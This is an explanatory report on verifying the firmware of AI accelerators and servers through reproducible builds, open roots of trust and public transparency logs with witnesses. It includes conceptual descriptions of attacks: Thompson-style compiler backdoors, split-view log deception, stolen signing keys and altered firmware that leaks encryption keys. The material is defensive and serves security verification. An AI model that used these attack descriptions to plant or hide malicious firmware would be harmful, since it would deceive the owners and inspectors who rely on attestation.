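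The hosting company VPSBG's instructions for building OVMF, open-source firmware that starts virtual machines, show how exact such instructions must be. They specify one revision of the source and list the compiler, assembler and other tools from the Debian 13 operating system. The source must be in the folder /root/AMDSEV/ovmf, because a few modules include their file paths even in release builds. The firmware normally contains a bootloader that this service never uses, and building the bootloader would require files that Debian doesn't supply, so the build script substitutes an empty file. The script then compiles the four-megabyte image and compares its hash with the published one.

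### From a binary to an expected measurement

A matching binary does not by itself provide a reference value, because the hardware may measure more than that file. VPSBG rents out virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts a machine's memory and measures its contents at launch. The company also offers a measured-boot option.

1. The host loads the firmware into the new machine's memory.
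2. It writes hashes of the operating-system kernel, the initial disk and the kernel's command line into an area that the firmware reserves for them. The command line matters because its options can switch security features off.
3. AMD's security processor measures the firmware, including those hashes, and the starting state of each virtual processor.
4. The firmware checks the kernel and the other files against the hashes before it starts the kernel.

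Changing any of these inputs changes the final value. Two machines with identical software get different measurements if one has two virtual processors and the other has four. Onidel's *AMD SEV-SNP expected launch measurement verification*, a guide from another hosting company, also lists the processor model as an input.

The number of valid measurements grows quickly, as it does for the security chips in ordinary servers, but the customer doesn't have to collect them from running machines. AMD's method for calculating them is public, and the free program sev-snp-measure applies it to the files and settings. The customer can therefore build the binary from source code and calculate its measurement without asking a vendor for either.

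This takes time, so customers need notice of an update. VPSBG intends to give them at least seven days' warning, along with the new binary, its hash and the source details. The new firmware takes effect only when the customer restarts the machine. Large cloud companies sometimes have reasons to move faster. In *Transparency has value*, the developer deeglaze gives the example of BlackLotus, a 2023 firmware vulnerability that required forcing machines to restart with a fix. deeglaze still objects that a customer's machine can restart at any time with signed but unannounced firmware, and wants cloud companies to publish source and measurements well before each release.

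### Builds that outsiders can check today

AWS publishes the source of the firmware for its x86 virtual machines that use SEV-SNP. It compiles each release with Nix, a build system that keeps undeclared files out of the build and fixes the version of every tool. Customers can run the same build, compare the result with the firmware on their machine and calculate the expected measurement. The rebuild covers only the virtual machine's firmware, not the firmware of the AMD processor, which produces the attestation, or the operating system that the customer installs.

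deeglaze mentions two other cases. The Signal messaging service has a reproducible build of its contact discovery service, which tells users which of their phone contacts are on Signal. The service runs in an isolated area of an Intel processor, so users don't have to trust Signal's server operators with their address books. Signal names each release's branch in the public repository after the expected measurement. Project Oak, a Google project for checking how services handle data, has a reproducible build of stage0, a small piece of firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine. A small program is easier to rebuild and also easier to read.

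The largest set of current results is for coreboot, open-source firmware that starts a computer's main processor and is common in Chromebooks. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* (2026) reports on a test that compiles each image twice. The second build uses a different machine name, time zone, language and kernel version, with the clock set 398 days ahead. On November 9, 2026, the two builds were identical for each of the 151 images that the test built.

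That result covers only builds made with the same compiler and the same kind of processor, and it leaves out the payload, the program that coreboot starts next. The test also compares two of the project's own builds, while a customer needs to compare a rebuild with the firmware that a manufacturer shipped. Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification*, a guide for a firmware distribution that uses coreboot, works through such a comparison for a NovaCustom laptop. The hash of the rebuilt image doesn't match the release's. An automatic verifier would reject the machine for this mismatch, but the user has to run another tool to find out which parts differ and whether the difference is harmless.

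All of these examples run on general-purpose processors. None covers the firmware of an AI accelerator.

### What is open in an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and of nvTrust, its set of attestation tools. Gu and colleagues found that most of the other components involved in confidential computing are closed, either embedded in the GPU or available only as compiled files.

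| Component | Source code | Does the GPU measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Public | No |
| nvTrust attestation tools | Public | No |
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver, which programs use to run work on the GPU | Closed | No |
| Firmware for the GPU's internal processors | Closed | Yes |
| VBIOS | Closed | Yes |
| Fuses and hardware state | Not software | Yes |

None of the public code is measured in the GPU's attestation report. A customer can compile the kernel driver and have the main processor's attestation cover it, which would catch a modified driver like the one that passed NVIDIA's GPU check. But the customer can't compile the firmware whose hashes appear in the GPU's report, so rebuilding from source can't check most of what the report measures. Source code wouldn't help check the remaining entries either, because fuse settings describe the individual chip.

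Some of the closed firmware comes as files with the driver, including the images for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources. An outsider can disassemble these images but can't check them against source code. The CUDA components were also closed, so Gu and colleagues marked the confidentiality and integrity of CUDA data transfers as unknown.

### Open roots of trust

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022 to develop an open root of trust for data-centre chips, including GPUs. A root of trust is the part of the chip that starts first, holds the chip's identity key and signs its attestation reports. Caliptra's circuit design and firmware are both public, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project.

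Caliptra's firmware starts in three stages. The first is in read-only memory, and updates can change the other two, First Mutable Code and Runtime. CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to adopt the code without modification. If they do, chips from different companies that use the same release should report the same hashes for it, and a special build for one customer would be noticeable because its hashes would differ. Anyone can compile the source, and contributors have been preparing tables of the hash of each release.

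Publishing the source code for the root of trust doesn't make the rest of the chip's code public. That other code passes measurements to Caliptra, which stores them and includes them in signed reports. A GPU could therefore contain a fully open Caliptra that accurately reports the hash of secret firmware. If the code that takes a measurement is also closed, the vendor could make it submit a false measurement. Caliptra 2.0 adds a separate controller for the manufacturer's own firmware. Caliptra loads that firmware, so it can start more of the chip itself. Outsiders still can't rebuild a manufactured chip to confirm that its circuits and read-only memory match the public design.

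Caliptra's size is unlikely to deter chip makers. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, puts the complete subsystem at about 1.64 million logic gates, a tiny fraction of a data-centre GPU with tens of billions of transistors. The post describes "broad adoption" but names no product. Soon after the project began, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to put the block in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following shortly afterwards. CHIPS Alliance lists commitments for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips.

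The first two of those categories could include AI accelerators, but no company appears to have publicly confirmed a shipping accelerator that contains Caliptra. NVIDIA is a founder, but its GPUs are not among the listed commitments. Work on Caliptra continues. CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced October conference talks on Caliptra and related projects, with speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

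OpenTitan is an older open root of trust. Its Earl Grey design is a separate security chip that would sit beside an accelerator. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes how the chip's read-only code checks the next boot stage against public keys that the "Silicon Creator" stored in permanent memory. So even with an open design, one organisation decides which firmware can run, and the public source only helps others check its decisions. There appears to be no public evidence linking OpenTitan to a particular AI accelerator.

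The AI governance paper *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a processor that would enforce agreed rules on how people use an AI chip, and suggests building it by extending OpenTitan or Caliptra. It also makes the more ambitious suggestion of encouraging companies to open existing components, such as NVIDIA's GPU System Processor. That would give outsiders source code for some of the firmware that the GPU measures but only NVIDIA can now rebuild.

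### A compiler that inserts a backdoor

Rebuilding shows that a binary came from certain source code and a certain compiler. That may not be enough, because the compiler itself can insert malicious code. Ken Thompson described how in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His compiler detects when it is compiling the Unix login program and adds a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so Thompson added a second trick. The compiler also detects when it is compiling a new copy of itself, and adds both tricks to the copy. He could then delete them from the source, and every later version would still contain them, although neither program's source would show anything wrong.

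The standard way to avoid version differences in reproducible builds is to have everyone use the same compiler. If that compiler is compromised, all the rebuilders get the same altered firmware and their hashes match. Neither the coreboot test nor a customer following VPSBG's instructions could detect such an attack.

David A. Wheeler proposed a check in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Suppose compiler A has public source code S, and its developers produced A's binary by compiling S with A itself. The tester also needs an unrelated compiler, T.

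1. The tester compiles S with T. The result, A₁, contains different machine code from A because T generates different instructions. But it should behave the same way, since both came from S.
2. The tester compiles S again, this time with A₁. The result is A₂.
3. The tester compares A₂ with A. Two programs that behave identically have now compiled the same source, so their outputs should match bit for bit.

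If A contains Thompson's backdoor, A₂ will lack it and the two won't match. T can be slow, and can even have bugs or backdoors, provided they don't affect this test. The check misses the backdoor only if T contains a matching attack. In a 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a large, widely used C compiler, and used it to detect a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

The final comparison works only if builds are reproducible, meaning that compiling the same source always gives the same output. The test would suit a treaty because two rival states could each supply their own version of T, and an attacker would then have to compromise both in the same way.

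### Keeping builds reproducible for years

deeglaze supports reproducible builds but doubts that projects can maintain them. New versions of compilers and libraries tend to bring back differences, and many of the projects that firmware depends on have made no commitment to avoid them. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* also describes reproducibility at scale as technically challenging, because small differences such as timestamps make untampered binaries look altered. A verifier that rejects every mismatch would then reject many honest releases, and its operators might get used to making exceptions.

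The FOSDEM speakers recommend build systems that fix every input and isolate the build from the rest of the machine. They advise against common tools such as Dockerfiles, which don't restrict what a build can do. The recommended systems work as long as the old compilers and packages remain available, so somebody has to archive them. AI chips may stay in service for years, and an inspector might need to examine a release long after it was published.

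A release needs to be reproducible only once. deeglaze suggests that anyone who trusts their own build machine could rebuild a release and sign a statement that they got the same measurement. A verifier could then accept that statement instead of rebuilding the firmware during attestation. If several laboratories signed when the firmware came out, a failed rebuild five years later wouldn't invalidate their statements. For software that can't be reproduced even once, deeglaze favours running the build in protected hardware that certifies which source produced which binary.

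### Readers and rebuilders

Public source can still contain a harmful change. In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in the release files of xz, a widely used compression library. A contributor had hidden part of the backdoor in what looked like test data. Rebuilding an affected package from those files would have reproduced it. A vendor acting under government pressure could introduce a subtler flaw that looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and call it an accident if somebody found it.

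The defence is that people can read the source, and more people can read source code than disassembled machine code. AI is also reducing the work of reviewing it. *Mjolnir* describes AI agents that search root-of-trust firmware and circuit designs for vulnerabilities, then try to reproduce the vulnerabilities they find.

Source also helps identify which old versions are flawed. In an example from deeglaze, version 1.1 of a component introduces a bug that version 1.2 fixes. Someone with only the version numbers would conclude that 1.0 is outdated and unsafe, but the source shows that it never contained the bug. The verifier still has to remove flawed versions from the list, however, because they rebuild just as exactly as sound ones.

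Suppose that the vendor in the earlier example ships its altered build, e90b, to a single data centre. A verifier that accepts only values with matching public source will reject it, even if the vendor has signed the manifest. The same rule stops a thief who has stolen both the firmware key and the manifest key. To get e90b accepted, the vendor or the thief would have to publish the code that copies encryption keys to a hidden area of memory, either openly or disguised as something harmless. Like any other way of improving the list, the rule doesn't help against false reports.

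The rule also works only if somebody rebuilds the firmware. Few customers will spend days setting up an old compiler to check a file that appears to work, and each may assume that others have done so. One competent rebuilder would be enough to discover that e90b doesn't match the published source, but only if they have heard of e90b. The vendor could also give the verifier source containing the disguised change and show everyone else the ordinary version. The verifier's rebuild would match, and nobody else would have a reason to look. Rebuilders and verifiers therefore need a way to confirm that they all have the same source and list of releases, which a public log could provide.

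## The case for a public log of approved firmware

Supporters of transparency logs want a vendor's approval of firmware to count only if it is public. The vendor enters the hash of each firmware release in a public list that nobody can edit unnoticed. Verifiers accept only hashes on that list, or chips start only firmware whose hash is on it. The vendor in the earlier example could still approve e90b, the build that copies encryption keys to a hidden area of memory, but everyone would be able to find out, even if the vendor approved it for only one data centre.

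A log would also show whether rebuilders and verifiers have the same source and list of releases. *System Transparency Logging* outlines one such log and raises this problem with reproducible builds. It assumes an unusually strong attacker, who holds the software provider's signing keys, controls its release system, runs the log and has corrupted some of the outside parties that check the log. If a customer's machine accepts only logged software, even this attacker has to leave a public trace of a malicious file before the machine will take it, so the attacker can't keep the file secret by sending it to only a few machines.

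A signature alone leaves no such trace. *How to design a verifiable system*, from Transparency.dev, a site about transparency logs that is linked to Google's TrustFabric team, gives the example of a phone maker whose signing key is stolen. The thief can send one user a malicious update that nobody else will see. A well-designed log also offers more protection than NVIDIA's public list of manifests, because outsiders can detect when an entry has been deleted or when one reader has been shown a different version.

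### Certificate Transparency and the DigiNotar break-in

The idea comes from web security. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that web address. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. Browsers trust several hundred authorities, and any of them can sign a certificate for any address.

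In July 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates in its name. On August 28, somebody used a false certificate for google.com to intercept the connections of users in Iran. Ben Laurie, in *Certificate Transparency*, a 2014 article about the system he helped design at Google, writes that DigiNotar had known about the break-in for more than a month. Analysts found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar had no complete record of what the attacker had issued. DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20. The Dutch government had also relied on DigiNotar's certificates, and when they stopped working, people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically.

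A chip vendor has similar power, because other people's machines accept firmware that it signs. The owners of those machines have no complete list of the firmware signed with the vendor's key, and if someone steals the key, the vendor might not have one either.

That November, two Google engineers proposed a remedy in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011). Every certificate would go into a public log, browsers would reject any certificate without proof of logging, and the owners of web addresses would watch the log. They then considered what would happen if an authority issued a certificate it shouldn't have.

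- If the certificate isn't in a log, it has no proof, and browsers reject it.
- If it is in a log, browsers accept it, but the real owner of the address can see it and have it revoked.
- If a log's operator colludes and supplies a false proof, browsers may accept the certificate for a time. But the proof won't match the log that everyone else sees, and once somebody compares the two, the mismatch is evidence against the operator.

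Laurie and Langley conceded that the last case would leave users unprotected in the short term. They expected it to happen only once per log, because nobody would trust that log again.

The Internet Engineering Task Force published the first Certificate Transparency specification in June 2013, and browser makers have since used the logs to catch authorities that misissued certificates. The current specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), keeps the original aim of having browsers refuse unlogged certificates, so that authorities have to log every certificate they issue.

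Google also considered "notaries", services that scan the internet and report how often they have seen a certificate. Laurie objected that a certificate nobody has seen before may just be new. Counting how many machines report e90b has the same weakness. With a log, the verifier only has to check whether the vendor publicly approved the build, so it doesn't have to guess from how rare the build is.

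Firmware suits a public log better than certificates do in one respect: vendors release it far less often than authorities issue certificates, and can usually wait for proof that the log has added an entry. Certificate authorities refused to wait, possibly for hours or days, while a log added each new certificate, so the designers let the log return a signed promise to add it later. A colluding log operator can exploit that delay. Laurie mentions a slower design in which the log would also prove that monitors had seen an entry and had time to object. That would suit planned firmware releases, for which VPSBG already promises its customers seven days' notice, but an urgent security fix would need a faster route.

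The other difference makes firmware harder to monitor. Every web address has an owner who knows which certificates they requested and can easily recognise a false one. For firmware, only the vendor knows which releases it intended. It can spot an entry signed with a stolen key, but it has no reason to report its own misconduct.

### How the log proves what it contains

Anyone could check a log by downloading all of it every day and comparing copies with other readers. To avoid that work, logs use a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of entries into a single hash. The tree below has eight entries, and *H* is the hash function.

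```
                       root
                 /              \
            h1234                h5678
           /     \              /     \
        h12       h34        h56       h78
       /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
      h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
      |    |    |    |     |    |    |    |
entry 1    2    3    4     5    6    7    8
```

Each hash in the bottom row is the hash of one entry, so h3 = *H*(entry 3). Each hash above that row is the hash of the two below it, so h34 = *H*(h3, h4), and the root is *H*(h1234, h5678). Changing one character of entry 3 changes h3, h34, h1234 and the root.

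The operator regularly signs and publishes a *checkpoint*, which contains the number of entries and the root hash. By signing the root hash, the operator commits itself to every entry beneath it. The checkpoint in *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) also includes the time and takes up 112 bytes, however long the log is.

An *inclusion proof* lets a verifier confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading the other entries. Suppose entry 3 is the vendor's approval of 7c41, its ordinary firmware. The verifier has the entry and a checkpoint for eight entries, and the operator sends it the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier then does four calculations.

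1. h3 = *H*(entry 3)
2. h34 = *H*(h3, h4)
3. h1234 = *H*(h12, h34)
4. root = *H*(h1234, h5678)

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 3 is in the log. To fake a proof for a missing entry, the operator would have to find hashes that combine into the same root, which nobody can do if the hash function is secure.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one level, so a log of 16 entries needs four hashes and a log of a million (about 2²⁰) needs about 20. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, which easily fits in a firmware update.

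A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the verifier kept a checkpoint from when the log had six entries. The root at that time was *H*(h1234, h56), because entries 7 and 8 didn't exist yet. The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the verifier calculates both the old root and the current one from them.

- Old root = *H*(h1234, h56)
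- New root = *H*(h1234, *H*(h56, h78))

Both roots must match the checkpoints. If the operator had replaced entry 3 in the meantime, the old and new roots would depend on different values of h1234, and no single value would produce both. Deleting or reordering old entries would also cause a mismatch. The operator can still alter its own files, but anyone with an earlier checkpoint can then prove it.

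### One log for the victim and another for everyone else

These proofs don't show that everybody is looking at the same log. A dishonest operator could keep two logs, and show the one containing the approval of e90b only to the verifier that checks Machine B, the machine with the altered firmware. Everyone else would see the log without that entry. Both logs would grow properly and have valid proofs. This is called a split view, and Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that a reader who communicates only with the operator can never detect it.

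Readers therefore have to compare checkpoints through some other channel. In 2014, Laurie suggested "gossip", in which browsers would pass checkpoints to the websites they visited and collect others in return. Meiklejohn and colleagues reported in 2020 that hardly anyone had deployed such a scheme. They proposed instead using *witnesses*, independent parties that countersign checkpoints. A verifier accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

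The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, sets out what a witness does.

1. The log operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, with a consistency proof that starts from the last checkpoint the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and confirms that the proof starts from the right place.
3. It checks the proof. If the log hasn't grown, the old and new root hashes must be identical.
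4. It stores the new checkpoint, then returns a countersignature with the time on it.

Once an honest witness has signed a checkpoint that includes e90b, it will never sign one for the other log, because no consistency proof connects the two. The witness has to check and store each checkpoint in a single operation. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could leave it with the older checkpoint stored, and the operator could then rewrite the entries added after that checkpoint.

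Witnesses take few resources to run because they keep only one checkpoint per log and don't read the entries. One witness can therefore serve logs on any subject, and a state could run one without seeing any company's firmware. However, Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* notes that a witness for a firmware log couldn't tell whether the firmware was legitimate.

### How many witnesses are enough

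Suppose there are *n* witnesses and every reader requires countersignatures from *k* of them. For a split view, the operator needs *k* countersignatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints, or 2*k* in total. If every witness signed only one of the two, there would be at most *n* countersignatures. So at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. Honest witnesses never do that, which means that all of those who signed both are corrupt. A split view therefore fails as long as

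number of corrupt witnesses < 2*k* − *n*

With nine witnesses and seven required countersignatures, any two sets of seven witnesses share at least 2 × 7 − 9 = 5 members, so the scheme can withstand four corrupt witnesses. Two conflicting checkpoints could each get the four corrupt countersignatures, but each would need three more from honest witnesses. An honest witness countersigns only one of the two, so the attack would need six honest witnesses, and there are only five. With five corrupt witnesses, the attack works. The operator shows one log to two of the four honest witnesses and the other log to the remaining two, and each checkpoint gets 5 + 2 = 7 countersignatures.

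Requiring more countersignatures makes split views harder to create, but it then takes fewer witnesses to block the log by refusing to sign or going offline. The table shows this trade-off for nine witnesses.

| Countersignatures required | Corrupt witnesses needed for a split view | Absent or unwilling witnesses that can block the log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 |
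| 9 | 9 | 1 |

A simple majority gives little protection, since one corrupt witness can defeat it. On the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs signed checksums, Niels Möller showed that *k* must be more than two-thirds of *n* for a "*k* out of *n*" rule to be safe when only *k* witnesses are honest. With nine witnesses, *k* must therefore be at least seven. A rule of five out of eight would be unsafe with only five or six honest witnesses.

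Delays are unlikely to be a problem for a firmware log. Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated networks in which every message took a tenth of a second. When an eighth of the witnesses were corrupt, a new checkpoint received enough approvals in under half a second. It took about three seconds in their harshest setting, where a quarter of the witnesses were corrupt and the rest might be online only 90% of the time.

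The formula assumes that the witnesses are independent. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda, 2025) describes a small public service for looking up encryption keys, which requires countersignatures from two of three witnesses. By the formula, one corrupt witness could allow a split view. Geomys, the company that runs the service, also runs one of the witnesses, so in principle it could split its own log. Transparency.dev describes a larger network of 15 devices called ArmoredWitnesses, kept by custodians around the world. But one team at Google is responsible for all of them, and a government that distrusted Google might count them as a single witness.

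The readers who most need to see the same log are the verifiers, who accept firmware, and the *monitors*, who check the entries for ones that shouldn't be there. They can require different numbers of countersignatures from the *n* witnesses. If verifiers require *a* and monitors require *b*, at least *a* + *b* − *n* witnesses must have signed both the checkpoint shown to verifiers and the one shown to monitors. Valsorda gives the example of ten witnesses, with clients (here, verifiers) requiring three countersignatures and monitors eight. The minimum overlap is 3 + 8 − 10 = 1, so this arrangement is safe only if all ten witnesses are honest.

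An operator can also hide an entry without splitting the log, by showing monitors an old checkpoint. That checkpoint is genuine and consistent with the newer one, but it dates from before the operator added e90b. Monitors can detect this by checking the times on the countersignatures. Valsorda's first version lacked this check, and adding it took 15 lines of code. The witness specification still leaves open how monitors should obtain enough countersignatures.

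### Four attempts on Google's demonstration device

*Firmware Transparency* (2025), by Google engineers, demonstrates a log with a simulated device. The vendor submits each firmware file to the log, along with a signed manifest that gives the file's hash. The update sent to the device contains the firmware, the manifest, a checkpoint and an inclusion proof. The device checks all four every time it starts. A monitor downloads each new log entry and examines the firmware.

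The instructions then have the user play an attacker who makes four attempts to run malicious firmware.

1. **Overwriting the firmware.** The attacker has access to the device and replaces the firmware file. The device hashes the new file, finds that the result differs from the hash in the manifest and refuses to start.
2. **Editing the manifest.** The attacker puts the malicious file's hash in the manifest. The hashes now match, but the edit has invalidated the vendor's signature, and the device still refuses to start.
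3. **Signing with a stolen key.** The attacker steals the vendor's key and signs the edited manifest. The signature is valid, but the manifest isn't in the log, so the root calculated from the inclusion proof doesn't match the checkpoint.
4. **Logging the firmware.** The attacker breaks into the vendor's offices and submits the malicious firmware to the log. It now has a valid proof, which is all the device needs to accept it. But the monitor has seen the new entry, and the vendor learns that somebody has been using its key.

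Ordinary secure boot would also stop the first two attempts. The log check stops the third, whereas a device that checked only signatures would have run the firmware. In the fourth, the attacker can succeed only by publishing the malicious file.

Detection would be harder in practice than in the demonstration, where the monitor searches each file for "H4x0r3d", a word planted in the malicious firmware. Real attackers wouldn't include such a marker. The vendor would still recognise an entry it hadn't made, but if the vendor were complicit, somebody else would have to find the harmful code without knowing what to search for.

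Witnesses are also optional in the demonstration. An attacker who stole the log operator's key as well as the vendor's could add the firmware to a private copy of the log and generate a valid proof. The monitor checks only the public copy, so it would not detect the addition. A device would have to require countersignatures from witnesses to resist that attack.

Google's *Firmware Transparency demo design* anticipates attackers inside the vendor, including coerced employees. An insider might slip a change into the source code before the official build, so that the vendor's system compiles and signs it. The log preserves evidence of the change but doesn't prevent it. If the firmware is reproducible and the public source lacks the change, a rebuild will automatically reveal the difference. If it isn't reproducible, investigators still have the firmware file and can find out which releases were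 affected.

### What a log entry should contain

A log containing only hashes would show that the vendor had approved something, but it would give readers little to examine. Valsorda calls designing the entry the most important part of building a log, because monitors need enough information to find the entries that concern them. An entry for AI-chip firmware would need at least six items.

| Item | What readers can do with it |
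|---|---|
| Hash of the firmware | Match the entry with a chip's measurement |
| Version number | Notice a version the vendor never announced, or two hashes for one version |
| Device model | Find every release for a particular chip |
| Source commit, which identifies one exact state of the source code | Get the code the firmware came from, if it is public |
| Toolchain, the compiler and other tools used | Rebuild the firmware and compare hashes |
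| Location of the binary | Download the firmware and disassemble it |

If the chip measures something other than the plain file, as AMD's processors do when they start a virtual machine, the entry should also include the expected measurement or the method for calculating it.

Logs already in use contain most of these items. According to Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, entries for the USB Armory, a small security computer, give the source commit, toolchain and binary hash, so anyone can rebuild a release and check the entry. They also include a signature, which lets the signing key's owner notice releases they didn't make. The log for the Go programming language records the name, version and hash of each software package, so anyone can check that no version has two hashes.

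The same rule would be useful for NVIDIA's GPUs, whose manifests may allow a second build under an existing version number. If the log allowed only one hash per model and version, a monitor could detect a second build automatically, without understanding the firmware. The vendor could avoid the rule by giving e90b its own version number, but it would then have to explain the extra release in the log.

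The binary has to remain available. If the file disappears, monitors can't tell whether the vendor lost it or is hiding it. Google's design assumes that vendors make their firmware public, and the log operator promises to supply every firmware image as well as the list of manifests. Monitors could at least disassemble the closed firmware files that come with NVIDIA's driver. A vendor that wouldn't release even the binary could log only a hash, which would reveal that a release existed but not what it did.

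Monitors have to download every entry, even if they care about only one chip. Transparency.dev explains that a search service could leave out a result, and an ordinary log cannot prove that the results are complete. Downloading everything is a burden with certificate logs, which are enormous, but a firmware log for AI chips would probably grow by no more than a few thousand entries a year, so one person could copy all of it onto a laptop.

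### Checking the log on the chip or at the verifier

Either the chip or the verifier could require a log entry. In Google's demonstration, the device does. A chip built this way would start firmware only if it came with an inclusion proof and enough countersignatures. Alternatively, the chip could stay unchanged, and the verifier could reject any attestation report with a measurement that isn't in the log.

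| | Chip checks at boot | Verifier checks the report |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to unlogged firmware | It doesn't start | It runs, but the machine fails attestation |
| Chips already sold | Need an update, if one is possible | Work unchanged if they support attestation |
| Who chooses the log and witnesses | The vendor | Each verifier |
| Changing that choice later | Difficult if it is in read-only memory | A change of settings |
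| Machines that nobody attests | Protected | Unprotected |

A check on the chip also protects owners who have never heard of attestation, and it prevents unlogged firmware from running and stealing data before a verifier notices. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the proof of logging comes with the update. But the check has to be in code that an attacker can't replace. Google put it in the bootloader for the demonstration and expects real products to put it in read-only memory or somewhere similarly secure. The keys of the log and its witnesses would then have to last as long as the chip, or the chip would need a safe way to replace them. If the log shut down, the vendor might be unable to ship security fixes.

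The vendor also writes the code that does the checking. It could include a hidden exception for its own key, which customers would have difficulty finding if the read-only code is secret. Enforcement by the chip therefore protects well against someone who steals the vendor's key, but only weakly against the vendor itself.

A verifier such as a bank or a treaty inspectorate could adopt the rule for its own checks without the vendor building anything into the chip. It could choose witnesses it trusts and keep its own copy of the log. The vendor would only have to log its releases, and a large enough group of customers could demand that. Certificate Transparency spread in a similar way, because Google could change Chrome without first changing every website.

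If a chip running altered firmware falsely reports the hash of an approved version, the verifier will find that hash in the log. A sound check in read-only memory could have prevented the altered firmware from starting, so a high-stakes system would benefit from having both the check and the log.

Laurie argued that even partial adoption by browsers would give the rest "herd immunity", since a false certificate used widely would soon reach a browser that checked. A targeted firmware release wouldn't spread like that, because the vendor knows which machines it is sending the firmware to and can pick ones whose verifiers don't require logging. A customer worried about being singled out therefore has to require logging in its own verifier.

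### Logged firmware can still be malicious

Laurie wrote that logging software does not prevent it from being malicious, though it makes targeted malware much harder to deploy. *Firmware Transparency* claims only that logged firmware is "discoverable", not that it is good. If the vendor logged e90b as a "maintenance release", its inclusion proof would be as valid as the one for 7c41. The owner of Machine A could then find the entry and download the file, but would still have to discover that the firmware copied encryption keys.

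The log helps most against altered firmware that is sent only to selected customers or signed with a stolen key, because both attacks depend on secrecy. It helps less when the vendor releases altered firmware to everyone, because every customer already has the file. Even then, the log gives researchers a permanent copy and proof that the vendor approved it, which could matter years later if the vendor denies having shipped it.

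A log alone doesn't stop verifiers from accepting old, flawed releases. Nobody can remove an entry, so a vulnerable release from 2024 will still have a valid inclusion proof in 2030. The proof also doesn't show whether a release is the latest one. The demonstration paper suggests letting people add signed notes about earlier entries, such as a warning of a security hole, and building an index that shows every note about a given release. Verifiers could check these notes before accepting a release, but they would have to decide whose warnings to believe, since a rival vendor or a hostile state could write one too.

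Logging also doesn't determine what happens after a monitor finds a problem. Browser makers can stop trusting a certificate authority, as they did with DigiNotar, which then went bankrupt. Google's design for firmware mentions only damage to the vendor's reputation and possible legal action, and it doesn't specify who could expel a misbehaving log. A customer with thousands of GPUs from one vendor can't easily stop trusting that vendor. It could refuse the suspicious release and keep running the previous one, if that version is still safe.

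## Firmware and software logs now in use

Google, Apple and Meta already log software for phones and cloud services, and Google also logs the firmware of a small security device. The logs differ most in which party rejects unlogged code. A Pixel phone will start an unlogged operating system if Google's key has signed it, but an iPhone won't send data to one of Apple's AI servers unless the server's software is in the log.

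### Pixel phones and Android apps

Google keeps a public log of the official operating-system images for the Pixel 6 and later phones. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, each entry contains a build fingerprint (a readable name for a particular build) and a VBMeta digest (a hash of the data that the phone's secure boot uses to check the operating system). Google also offers the images for download so researchers can take them apart. It signs images and adds log entries in separate processes, so someone who stole only the signing key couldn't log a malicious image.

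An owner can check a phone against the log by connecting it to a computer and following the procedure in Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*.

1. The owner asks the phone for its build fingerprint and VBMeta digest.
2. A short script joins the two into the text of a log entry.
3. Google's open-source tool checks the inclusion proof for this text against the log's published checkpoint. It prints "OK" if the entry is in the log and "FAILURE" if it isn't.

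The first step depends on the phone's operating system to report the digest correctly, and an altered system could return the official digest. Google directs owners who want the highest confidence to a longer procedure. Outsiders continually check that the log only grows, and Google supplies free witness software for this. But the owner's check doesn't require any countersignatures, so Google could show one owner a different log.

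The log protects owners only if someone runs the check. In a 2023 blog post, also called *Pixel Binary Transparency*, Google wrote that most owners would never need to run it, because the phone already verifies Google's signature when it starts. If few owners check, the log is weakest against targeted attacks. If one owner in 10,000 checked, an attack on a million phones would reach about 100 owners who check, but an attack on a single phone would almost certainly reach none.

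Google extended logging to much more of its Android software in 2026. In *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, it promises a log entry for every production Google app released after May 1, 2026, including Google Play Services, and for Mainline modules, which are parts of the operating system that Google updates through its app store. Google calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". It states that if a Google-signed app released after that date isn't in the log, Google did not intend to release it. Outsiders can therefore tell that something has gone wrong without understanding what the unlogged app does.

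Each Mainline entry contains a hash of the whole file, the hash type, and the module's name and version number. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* says the company plans to connect this log to a public network of witnesses. In the third quarter of 2026, Google moved to a new version of the log with a different signing key and kept the old log as a read-only archive. A chip with the old key in read-only memory would have rejected every new release.

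### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

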